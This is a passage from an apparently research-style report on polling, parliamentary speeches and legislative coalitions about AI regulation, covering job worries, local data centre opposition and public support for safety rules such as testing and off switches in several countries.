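American polls can't show whether the party gap on AI reflects a general difference between left and right or something particular to the United States, which has two main parties and a president, Donald Trump, who has championed the AI industry. If left and right also disagree about AI in other countries, Trump can't be the whole explanation. Surveys abroad also provide another test of whether occupation shapes opinion, because people do similar jobs in countries with very different politics.

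### Support for regulation in seven countries

The widest comparison is Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey of at least 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.28. Americans averaged 5.40, between Germans (5.30) and the British (5.54). Support was highest in China (5.59) and lowest in India (4.77).

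The table shows estimated differences in support between people from the same country who are alike in the other traits measured. Where the margin of error is larger than the estimate, chance could explain the difference.

| Group | Compared with | Difference in support (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals and managers | People outside the labour force | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Skilled non-manual workers | People outside the labour force | −0.01 | 0.15 |
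| Manual workers | People outside the labour force | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Aged 35–49 | Aged 18–34 | +0.18 | 0.15 |
| Aged 50–64 | Aged 18–34 | +0.45 | 0.14 |
| Aged 65 or over | Aged 18–34 | +0.60 | 0.15 |
| Middle level of education | Low level | +0.50 | 0.14 |
| High level of education | Low level | +0.66 | 0.14 |
| See AI as a high risk | See AI as a low risk | +0.63 | 0.15 |
| On the left | In the centre | +0.09 | 0.11 |
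| On the right | In the centre | −0.04 | 0.13 |

The occupational differences are close to zero, and the margins of error are narrow enough to rule out large ones. Age also counts against the occupational claim, since people over 65 were the most supportive of regulation and most of them have probably retired, so they have no job to lose to AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that concern about displacement is widespread rather than concentrated in particular occupations. The question may also be too general to make people think about jobs.

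The four occupational categories are too broad to settle the question, since translators and surgeons both count as professionals. Holding education and income constant may also hide some of occupation's influence. People with high incomes scored 0.62 points above those with low incomes, so a well-paid, highly educated professional would score about 1.3 points above a low-paid manual worker with little schooling (0.66 + 0.62). Education mostly comes before the job, so that part of the difference largely reflects who enters which job, but income comes from the job itself.

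Careless answers may have weakened some relationships too. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check. People who chose the midpoint of the risk scale were 0.21 points less supportive of regulation than people who saw little risk, perhaps because inattentive people choose the middle of every scale.

Ideology made as little difference as occupation. Before collecting the data, Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would more strongly prefer government regulation to regulation by technology companies, but the difference was modest. The cross-country experiment by Battiston and colleagues also gave little sign of opposing camps, since political messages about AI reduced support for the more extreme petitions.

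However, Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology, not party, with questions about income equality, public ownership and government responsibility. An American who votes Republican but wants the government to do more for the poor could count as left-wing or centrist. Party loyalty could therefore divide Americans on AI even if economic ideology doesn't.

Personal worry about AI also seems to go beyond jobs. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether they expected AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare to help or harm them. In all three areas, those who expected harm leaned more towards rules that put safety first. Occupation can hardly explain why someone fears AI in warfare, even if it could explain why they fear AI at work.

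### Left and right in Britain

British people on the right are more positive about AI than those on the left, much as Republicans are now less worried than Democrats. For *BSA 42*, a British Social Attitudes report, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked people how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. Subtracting concern from benefit gives a score from −3 to +3. The table compares the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third on seven of the uses.

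| Use of AI | Left | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facial recognition in policing | +0.8 | +1.5 | 0.7 |
| Judging whether people will repay loans | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Large language models | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0.1 |
| Detecting cancer | +1.3 | +1.4 | 0.1 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

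The difference between left and right was largest for welfare and policing, which they disagree about anyway, and only 0.1 for large language models, the technology most likely to change office jobs. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what institutions do with AI. After adjusting for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, Sippy and colleagues still found that people on the right were more positive about every use except driverless cars, but the relationships were fairly weak.

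People on the left and right differed more in how much they worried than in how much benefit they saw. Among those on the left, 36% thought mental health chatbots were beneficial, compared with 35% on the right, but 68% on the left were concerned about them, compared with 59% on the right.

But the right supported regulation of AI as much as the left did, and Sippy and colleagues think income and digital skills may matter more. In the United States in mid-2026, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say government had done too little to regulate AI. The American question is partly about the performance of the government of the day, so the two results don't prove that Americans are more divided about regulation itself.

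The British report also helps test the idea that people feel better about AI when their own side is in power. It came out a year after the centre-left Labour Party took office, so the survey probably took place under a Labour government. If holding office were the main influence, the left should have been more positive than the right.

### Judgements of EU rules in Germany

In Germany, support for AI regulation appears to depend more on people's views of existing rules than on their politics. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) draws on a telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 or over, conducted on June 26–28, 2023. The European Union was still working on its AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI.

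The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend directly only on the variables with arrows pointing to it. An algorithm searched for the arrows that best fitted the answers, with a penalty for complexity, and repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to find which arrows were stable. The researchers ruled out arrows from opinions about AI to voting intention, so the model could not show opinions about AI changing people's votes.

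In the network, support for legal requirements on AI depended directly on people's views of the EU rules, their voting intention and whether they had recently seen media coverage of AI. The table gives the model's estimates of this support by group.

| Group, Germany, June 2023 | Support legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|
| Think the EU rules are not strict enough | 93% |
| Think the EU rules are appropriate | 92% |
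| Think the EU rules are too strict | 73% |
| Don't know what they think of the EU rules | 88% |
| Intend to vote for the left | 94% |
| Intend to vote for the right | 88% |
| Other, including non-voters | 84% |

Cremaschi and colleagues ranked the influences with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in one answer is accounted for by another. They report that views of the EU rules accounted for 32.9% of the variation and voting intention for 13.4%.

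These shares are much higher than the model's own probabilities imply. Overall, 90% of people supported legal requirements, so the variance is about 0.090 (0.90 × 0.10). Differences between groups with different views of the EU rules account for only 0.0040 of that, or about 4.5%, and almost all of it comes from the 11% who thought the rules too strict. The same calculation for voting intention gives between 1% and 3%, depending on the size of each voting group. Views of the rules explain more than voting intention does, but neither explains much of the variation between individuals.

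The ranking is also less informative than it looks, because someone who thinks EU rules are too strict has already expressed a view about regulating AI. About 77% of respondents had not heard of the EU rules, yet only 8% answered "don't know" when asked their opinion of them, so many people were probably reporting how they feel about rules in general.

Politics mattered more among people who saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity. In this group, 95% of left-wing voters and 87% of right-wing voters supported legal requirements. Among people who saw AI as an opportunity, or as both, the network had no direct link from voting intention to support for regulation. If the same holds elsewhere, growing worry about AI could make party matter more.

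The German model did not include occupation, so it can't compare the influence of jobs with that of party.

### Personal exposure against concern for the country

*New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, a new project by Grant, Green and Evans, addresses the occupational claim more directly. It examines how exposure to AI at work affects the regulation people want in Britain and the United States, and compares this with the effect of concern about the country's economy, labour market and democracy. Green and Grant also worked on the British survey of people who expected to win or lose from AI. The project's conference summary describes the surveys but gives no results.

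The researchers chose Britain and the United States because Britain has a stronger tradition of government intervention. If exposure at work predicted support for regulation in both countries, neither country's party system could easily explain the result. A difference between them would be harder to interpret, because they differ in many other ways. Within each country, the influence of exposure at work may also be hard to separate from that of worry about the national economy, since people in exposed jobs may worry more about the economy because of what they see at work.

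### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Party cues can divide voters over AI only if politicians take different sides in public. For *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. Keyword searches in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. The researchers then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify whether each speech connected AI to work, whether the speaker described a threat or an opportunity, and what response the speaker proposed. They did not give the model the speaker's party. In a check of 538 speeches, its classifications of relevance matched a human coder's 98% of the time.

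Only 5,317 speeches, or about one in 285, connected AI to work. The share rose from roughly 0.2% in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026 but remained small, so most voters have probably heard little from their representatives on the subject.

When speakers did propose a response, they most often supported adoption and investment (55.2% of responses), followed by regulation and restriction (21.8%), training (20.6%) and compensation (2.3%), which included unemployment insurance, basic income and shorter working hours. Chueri and Törnberg found that parties mostly argued about whether to accelerate the technology or control it, although researchers who study automation have often expected politics to revolve around compensating the losers.

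| Party family | AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine in ten speeches | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Regulation and adoption about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Adoption and investment |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives and radical right | An opportunity in 80% to 86% of speeches, a threat in about a third | Adoption and investment |

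The percentages cover only speeches that clearly described a threat or an opportunity. A speech could describe both, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

Left-wing parties generally spoke more about the threats of AI than right-wing parties did, which resembles the difference between Democratic and Republican voters in 2026. But the largest centre-left parties mostly supported adoption, and the radical left argued most strongly for restriction. The United States has no large party to the left of the Democrats, so supporters of restriction and adoption have to compete within the Democratic Party.

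Radical-right politicians sounded much like conservatives, even though several earlier studies found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to support the radical right. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries fit the radical right's usual message better than workplace regulation does.

Workers who feel threatened by AI could therefore move towards parties that want to speed it up. In the experiment that showed workers ChatGPT doing their tasks, those who felt threatened became warmer towards "backlash" parties and more supportive of regulation. Occupation might affect how such workers vote without leading them to a party that supports the AI laws they want.

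Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties of the same family to describe AI as an opportunity and support its adoption, while opposition parties spoke more about threats and regulation. This fits the American reversal, since Republicans became less worried and Democrats more worried around the time Trump returned to office. The comparison can't show that entering government changes what a party says. The differences between party families were larger than those between governing and opposition parties.

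The speeches are a poor guide to AI safety legislation, because Chueri and Törnberg chose only those that connected AI to work. Even among calls for regulation and restriction, 36% concerned copyright, creative work or the media, and 27% concerned protection against job losses. Parliaments may also have debated severe risks in speeches that never mentioned jobs.

Politicians seem more enthusiastic about adoption than the public is. In surveys conducted on April 16–29 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), majorities of the British public backed close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. Retraining guaranteed by the government had 53% support, as did a tax on companies to pay for it. Training comes up often in parliamentary speeches, but taxes and restrictions that slow adoption come up less often. Chueri and Törnberg caution that they can't establish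 a gap in representation, because studies of voters and studies of politicians cover different countries and periods.

### Canadian politicians and their constituents

*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* describes parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 constituents in Canada. The researchers grouped respondents by their beliefs about who gains and loses. Politicians most often thought technology complements workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Constituents were more likely to think it replaces workers, and they preferred protection against short-term harm.

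The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between politicians and constituents, so those do not fully explain it. The public is similarly divided. When Lundgren and Tallberg had people choose between regulatory proposals, the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among those with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs than among those with none of the three.

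The Canadian politicians were also more sceptical of technology's economic benefits if they served communities with high exposure to earlier automation. The researchers suggest that visible disruption could reduce political support for AI. Occupation could therefore matter through a whole community's experience, even where individual workers' jobs don't reliably predict the laws they want.

Earlier automation mostly affected factory work, however, so the most sceptical local politicians may represent towns where relatively few jobs are exposed to AI. Politicians in cities with many analysts and programmers may have seen little disruption so far.

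## Are worries about jobs, data centres and loss of control held by the same people?

A data centre can affect a community without eliminating any jobs there. These large computing facilities train and run AI models, and their neighbours have to contend with noise, water use and heavy demand for power. Economic exposure to a data centre therefore depends on a person's address and electricity bill, not their occupation. Hardly anyone has a particular occupational stake in whether people lose control of advanced AI systems, since an uncontrolled system would threaten programmers and roofers alike.

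### Losing work

Worry about jobs is the only one of the three that researchers have properly tested against occupation. Jacobs and Hartley and colleagues found that people in more exposed occupations are more likely to expect AI to take their jobs. Employed Democrats also worry more than employed Republicans.

Well-paid workers tend to hold jobs more exposed to AI, yet low earners were more worried in the Economic Innovation Group's 2025 survey. Rural workers were also more worried when asked about jobs in general. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

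Park reports that young adults' concern about AI has kept rising, along with their worry that it will take jobs. In a poll on May 9–11, YouGov (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older people to worry that AI would replace jobs they depended on, but also more likely to expect economic gains that benefit everyone.

Many people expect AI to help the economy without helping workers. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October poll of more than 7,300 adults. The share who expected faster economic growth was 10 points larger than the share who did not, but pessimists about whether AI would create more jobs outnumbered optimists by 30 points.

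Despite that pessimism, respondents opposed automation bans for most industries in a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3 and described in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries the magazine considers already most exposed to AI. Most voters work in neither, so they were probably reacting to disruption they had heard about in other people's jobs.

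### Having a data centre nearby

Opposition to local data centres grew quickly in 2026. The share of adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). In Politico's polling, opposition to a data centre within three miles of people's homes rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. In a mid-August Heatmap Pro poll of 2,045 registered voters, reported by TechRadar (2026), 75% were opposed.

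Polls find different levels of opposition to data centres partly because they ask different questions. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed on March 2–18, while Annenberg found 49% in about the same weeks. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and about three in ten did not take a side. Among people who did, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's poll and nearly three-quarters in Gallup's. Gallup also found that only 53% of Americans opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

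Most Democrats and most Republicans oppose local data centres, but Democrats do so more strongly. In Gallup's poll, 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed. Annenberg's later summer survey found total opposition of 69% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, reported in July that views had become more negative and more polarised over six months.

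Much of this party gap probably comes from attitudes to the environment. In January, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) found that 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, while 18% and 12% thought they were mostly bad for local jobs. Liberal Democrats account for most of the environmental gap, since 66% of them thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, compared with 38% of moderate and conservative Democrats.

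Total opposition in Gallup's March poll did not differ meaningfully by income, education, age or whether people lived in a city. It varied somewhat by region, at 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South and 63% in the West. Annenberg's summer survey did find a difference by age, with 70% of adults under 30 opposed, compared with 57% of those aged 65 or over.

Income does affect how much money it would take to win people's support for a data centre. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000 among households earning less than $75,000 and $50,000 among those earning more than $150,000. But 22% of non-supporters would require more than $1 million, so money would not win everyone over.

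No pollster appears to have compared opposition to data centres by occupation. An obvious test would compare electricians and construction workers, who might get work from a new data centre, with neighbours who would face only the drawbacks. In a follow-up survey in April, Gallup found that 55% of people who favour data centres mentioned job opportunities, while half of opponents mentioned excessive use of resources such as water and energy. Few opponents gave concerns about AI itself as their reason.

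Some people also worry more about AI raising electricity bills than about job loss. In a poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss.

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) tests local exposure more directly, by matching 2,191 data centre projects with the restrictions that county and city governments had adopted by October 2026. Governments had restricted data centres in 27% of the counties with a recorded project and in 10% of those without one. Governments were most likely to act in the first six months after a company announced its plans. Exposure matters, but 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions had no recorded project.

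The November 2026 elections provide better evidence than a poll because voters were making decisions. Miklian identified 42 ballot questions about data centres in 39 places across eight states, and the side opposed to development won every one, with a median of 77% of the vote. Of the 38 places Miklian could match with 2024 results, 29 had voted for Trump. The restrictive side won 80% of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump won 77% of the two-party vote, and 82% in Granville, Ohio, which Kamala Harris carried with 65%.

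Ballot results on data centres probably overstate opposition elsewhere, because questions reach the ballot mainly where people are already fighting over a project. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which big majorities of midterm voters opposed data centres in their own communities.

### Losing control of advanced systems

Almost no polls about loss of control compare answers by occupation. The closest is a YouGov survey of 2,177 adult citizens, conducted between February 18 and March 1, 2026, in which 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, a difference that could easily be chance. The question also covered any technology, not just AI. The party gap was larger, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned.

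The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has the most detailed figures by party on safety rules. It gives the questions and results from an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11. The table shows how the institute worded each proposal.

| Proposal, June 2026 | How the question was put | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | Agree or disagree | 88% | 83% | D +5 |
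| Congress should address the risk of losing control | Agree or disagree | 87% | 82% | D +5 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | Agree or disagree | 84% | 83% | D +1 |
| Safety tests required before release | With arguments for and against | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Formal review process, as considered by the White House | With arguments for and against | 64% | 66% | R +2 |
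| Government testing for national security risks | With arguments for and against | 56% | 65% | R +9 |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | With arguments for and against | 55% | 49% | D +6 |
| Required review, not voluntary review | Choice of two | 70% | 62% | D +8 |
| Formal review, not light-touch oversight | Choice of two | 76% | 64% | D +12 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, not "no regulation" | Choice of two | 73% | 56% | D +17 |

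In a sample of this size, the margin of error on a party gap is up to 10 points, so most of these gaps could be noise. The gap on a temporary ban is too large to be noise.

Democratic support for formal review of AI was 12 points higher when the question compared it with the review of new drugs than when it described an order that White House officials were considering. Republican support hardly differed between the two questions. The drug comparison did not mention the White House. Democratic support was also low for testing that the federal government was already arranging with AI companies. Some Democrats may like AI safety rules less when they picture the Trump administration running them, but the institute did not randomly assign the wordings, so other differences between the questions could be responsible.

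The September AP-NORC poll found broader agreement on goals. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting innovation. The two parties' supporters differed more on competition with other countries and on limiting environmental harm, as they do on data centres.

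Respondents could rate every priority very important, so the results don't show which one they would give up. Innovation and human control can conflict, such as when a safety review delays a release. In the same poll, the parties were 22 points apart on whether AI was developing too quickly, so voters who share a goal may still disagree about how urgent it is.

### Costs, rival arguments and sponsors

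Respondents could easily agree with an off switch because the AI Policy Institute did not say who would pay for it, how it would work or what might happen if someone used it. Between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with the three statements about control, which came without any counterargument. Support for the three testing and review measures that came with arguments on both sides ranged from 59% to 71%. The wording probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it, because the proposals also differ.

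However, people can support a rule even when they find the argument against it convincing. A University of Maryland survey asked about requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions. The argument against the rule was that it would be government overreach and violate companies' privacy. Most respondents found this convincing, but 74% still favoured the rule, including 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. Overall support was similar in 2024, at 72%.

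Stating a price might reduce support more than an argument would. RealClearPolling reports that only 12% would support a data centre that raised monthly energy prices by $50. No pollster appears to have asked about a safety rule with a comparable stated cost. The nearest equivalent is the British survey by King's College London, in which majorities backed close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

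Some of the organisations that pay for these polls want particular answers. *NEW POLLING* (2026), from the climate advocacy group Climate Power, reports that voters supported data centres running on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those running on fossil fuels by 16. The 41-point swing shows that wording affects the answers, but it also supports the group's cause.

Time describes the AI Policy Institute as a nonprofit that advocates caution on AI. In an earlier poll, the institute asked voters to choose between moving as fast as possible and a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three-quarters of voters in each party chose the careful approach, which is unsurprising because the question tied it to stopping terrorists.

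Sponsorship does not seem to explain the high support for safety rules, though. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the commercial polling firm Verasight, reports even higher figures than the institute's. Of 1,690 adults surveyed, 89% wanted companies to disclose safety test results, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

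The AI Policy Institute's leanings are easier to see in how it presents its results. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences negligible and names an 11-point gap on export controls as the widest in the study, although its figures include the 17-point gap on a temporary ban. It also reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans would accept a local data centre with AI guardrails, but both options in that question allowed the data centre. When voters could choose to keep it out, 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose the data centre with guardrails.

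### Broad support and low salience

Safety rules are popular, but few people vote on them. In The Argument's poll, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, so the difference could be slightly larger or zero. Either way, voters who expected extinction were hardly any more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue.

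Other measures of how important voters consider AI also show that it is not yet a leading issue, though it is gaining. Gizmodo reported a ranking by the polling firm Blue Rose Research in which AI came 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the previous year. At the November midterms, about four in ten voters chose the economy as the country's top issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

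Data centres seem closer to influencing votes. In January, Americans were slightly more likely to support candidates who favoured building them, but Politico found that by October they were more likely to oppose such candidates. People often misjudge what will change their vote, so the direction of the shift is more informative than its size.

### Do the three worries go together?

The three worries overlap, but they don't rise and fall together. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between Annenberg's two surveys. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, but neither change was statistically significant. If people had turned against AI in general, all three measures would probably have changed.

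AI use also predicts whether people expect AI to harm the country, but not whether they oppose a local data centre. Heavy users and non-users still differed in expecting harm after Annenberg adjusted for party, age, education and income. But 60% of heavy users opposed a local data centre, almost the same as the 64% of non-users, and how much people used AI in the first survey did not predict their opposition to data centres in the second.

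The worries may differ most clearly by age. Young adults are the most worried about jobs and, since the summer, the most opposed to local data centres. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, however, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. Young voters were also less likely than voters overall to want an off switch (74% against 86%) or to prefer required review to voluntary review (50% against 65%).

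This pattern needs confirming in other surveys. The institute recruited people through online panels that anyone can join, and careless answers could lower the measured agreement with a popular statement. In Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were slightly more likely than those aged 65 or over to think government had done too little to regulate AI.

There is some evidence that opposition to data centres is linked to wider worries about AI. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning data centres from their community and allowing them with no rules on AI, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was allowing them with AI guardrails, which included safety requirements and job protections but nothing about water or electricity prices, 38% did. So perhaps a third of that 57% were objecting partly to unregulated AI, although some may simply have preferred whichever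 option sounded like a compromise.

Evidence is missing on whether people who fear for their jobs also want rules against losing control of AI. The AI Policy Institute did not ask voters about their occupation or job prospects. Annenberg's spring survey covered both job worry and regulation, so its researchers could compare the answers. In a related comparison they have published, 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country still thought government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 65% of all adults, according to ScienceBlog.

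Many people who are not worried about AI overall still support regulation. So to show whether job worry adds to support for safety rules, a survey would probably have to include workers who feel secure as well as those who feel threatened.

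## What coalitions have formed around AI legislation, and what could hold one together?

Elected officials decide whether public worry about AI becomes law, and party predicted which AI laws they wanted even before ChatGPT came out. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and a different 504 in May and June 2023. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which narrowed the party gap from 32 points to 16. The difference between the two rises was not statistically significant, so the gap may have narrowed by less.

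Officials in the two parties expected AI to have similar effects. After adjusting for traits such as age, education and the kind of place each official served, Hatz and colleagues found detectable differences between the parties on only 2 of 17 expected effects, those on physical health and quality of life. But they found detectable differences in support for 13 of 15 policies, all except stricter data privacy rules and a ban on police use of facial recognition.

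The table shows the gap between Democrats and Republicans on some of these policies, on a five-point scale of agreement. Each gap is twice the published coefficient because the regression coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2.

| Policy | Democrats' support minus Republicans' (points on a five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 1.7 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.3 |
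| Wage subsidies where pay falls | 1.3 |
| Stronger social safety net | 1.1 |
| Government should regulate AI | 0.7 |
| Rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair | 0.6 |
| Tax on companies' use of robots | 0.6 |
| Retraining for workers who may lose jobs | 0.6 |

Officials were far more divided over most policies to compensate workers for lost jobs or wages than over safety rules, though the robot tax was an exception. Someone who wants both parties to vote for a safety bill therefore has a reason to keep compensation out of it.

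The evidence is old and comes from officials with little say over national AI policy. More than half thought their government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54% did not feel informed enough to make them. Each official saw only five of the 15 policies, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

### Why early state laws drew both parties

Jacobson and colleagues emailed all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 replied. Nearly two-thirds thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Neither answer differed much by party. But with about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, the margin of error on the gap between parties is about 18 points, so the survey could have missed a fairly large difference.

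The survey detected a partisan gap on how to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 67% wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred looser government oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself.

Jacobson and colleagues then traced how four laws passed. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate the software that courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. An early version of the bill required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to correct. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency alone. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature then voted unanimously to open the software's records to the public.

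The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft the Idaho bill. Its members make money when defendants have to post bail, so software that helps courts release people without bail threatens their business. Economic exposure clearly produced an AI law here, but the exposed party was an industry with experienced lobbyists, and its workers played no visible part.

Illinois passed a law in 2019 that required employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it contained no penalties.

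The contrast in Colorado was sharper. A 2021 bill required insurers to test whether their algorithms discriminated. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, while ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major exemptions. It passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 law paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. All six academic witnesses favoured it, and only an industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, testified against it. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one.

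Jacobson and colleagues conclude that four things decide whether an AI bill splits the parties: how its sponsors define the problem, how strict its tools are, who testifies, and which existing political fight it resembles. AI bills drew support from both parties while sponsors could still present the problem as new and ask only for disclosure. Bipartisan support became harder to win as AI became tied to issues the parties already contest, such as racial justice, and as developers organised their lobbying and sponsors moved on to stricter rules. The early agreement was also partly illusory, because Republicans may have backed disclosure to head off stronger rules, while Democrats saw it as a first step.

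All four cases are laws that passed, so they can't show how many bills failed because of party. They do suggest mixed prospects for AI safety legislation. Neither party is closely identified with the problem of losing control of an advanced system, which should help. But required testing and powers to shut systems down are the kind of formal regulation that Republican legislators liked least.

### What the 99 to 1 vote measured

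The largest coalition on an AI question so far formed to block a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were passing the bill under reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, so four Republican defections were enough to defeat the ban.

Opponents of the proposed ban on state AI regulation included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement on behalf of the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also campaigned against it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate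 pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

These opponents had different reasons. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws and disliked a provision that put popular internet grants at risk. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sponsored the amendment with Cantwell, wanted to protect children and musicians. Nashville's country music industry had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

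Musicians are a small occupation with an obvious stake in that law, which fits the research on self-interest, and they got it from a Republican state. But the law protects their work and would do nothing about severe risks from advanced AI.

Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had proposed the ban, had negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' voices. Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily if Blackburn had not pulled out. After the compromise collapsed, Cruz voted to remove the ban too. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep it.

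Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle, but told the trade publication MeriTalk that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's safety and online privacy. Some of the 99 senators would therefore probably vote for preemption as part of the right package.

### Preemption, state safety laws and a proposed halt to data centres

While Congress debated, two states passed laws on severe risks from AI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in both states, so neither law needed Republican votes.

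Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws challenged this approach. The next serious attempt at preemption in Congress was bipartisan. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. The suspension would probably have covered much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

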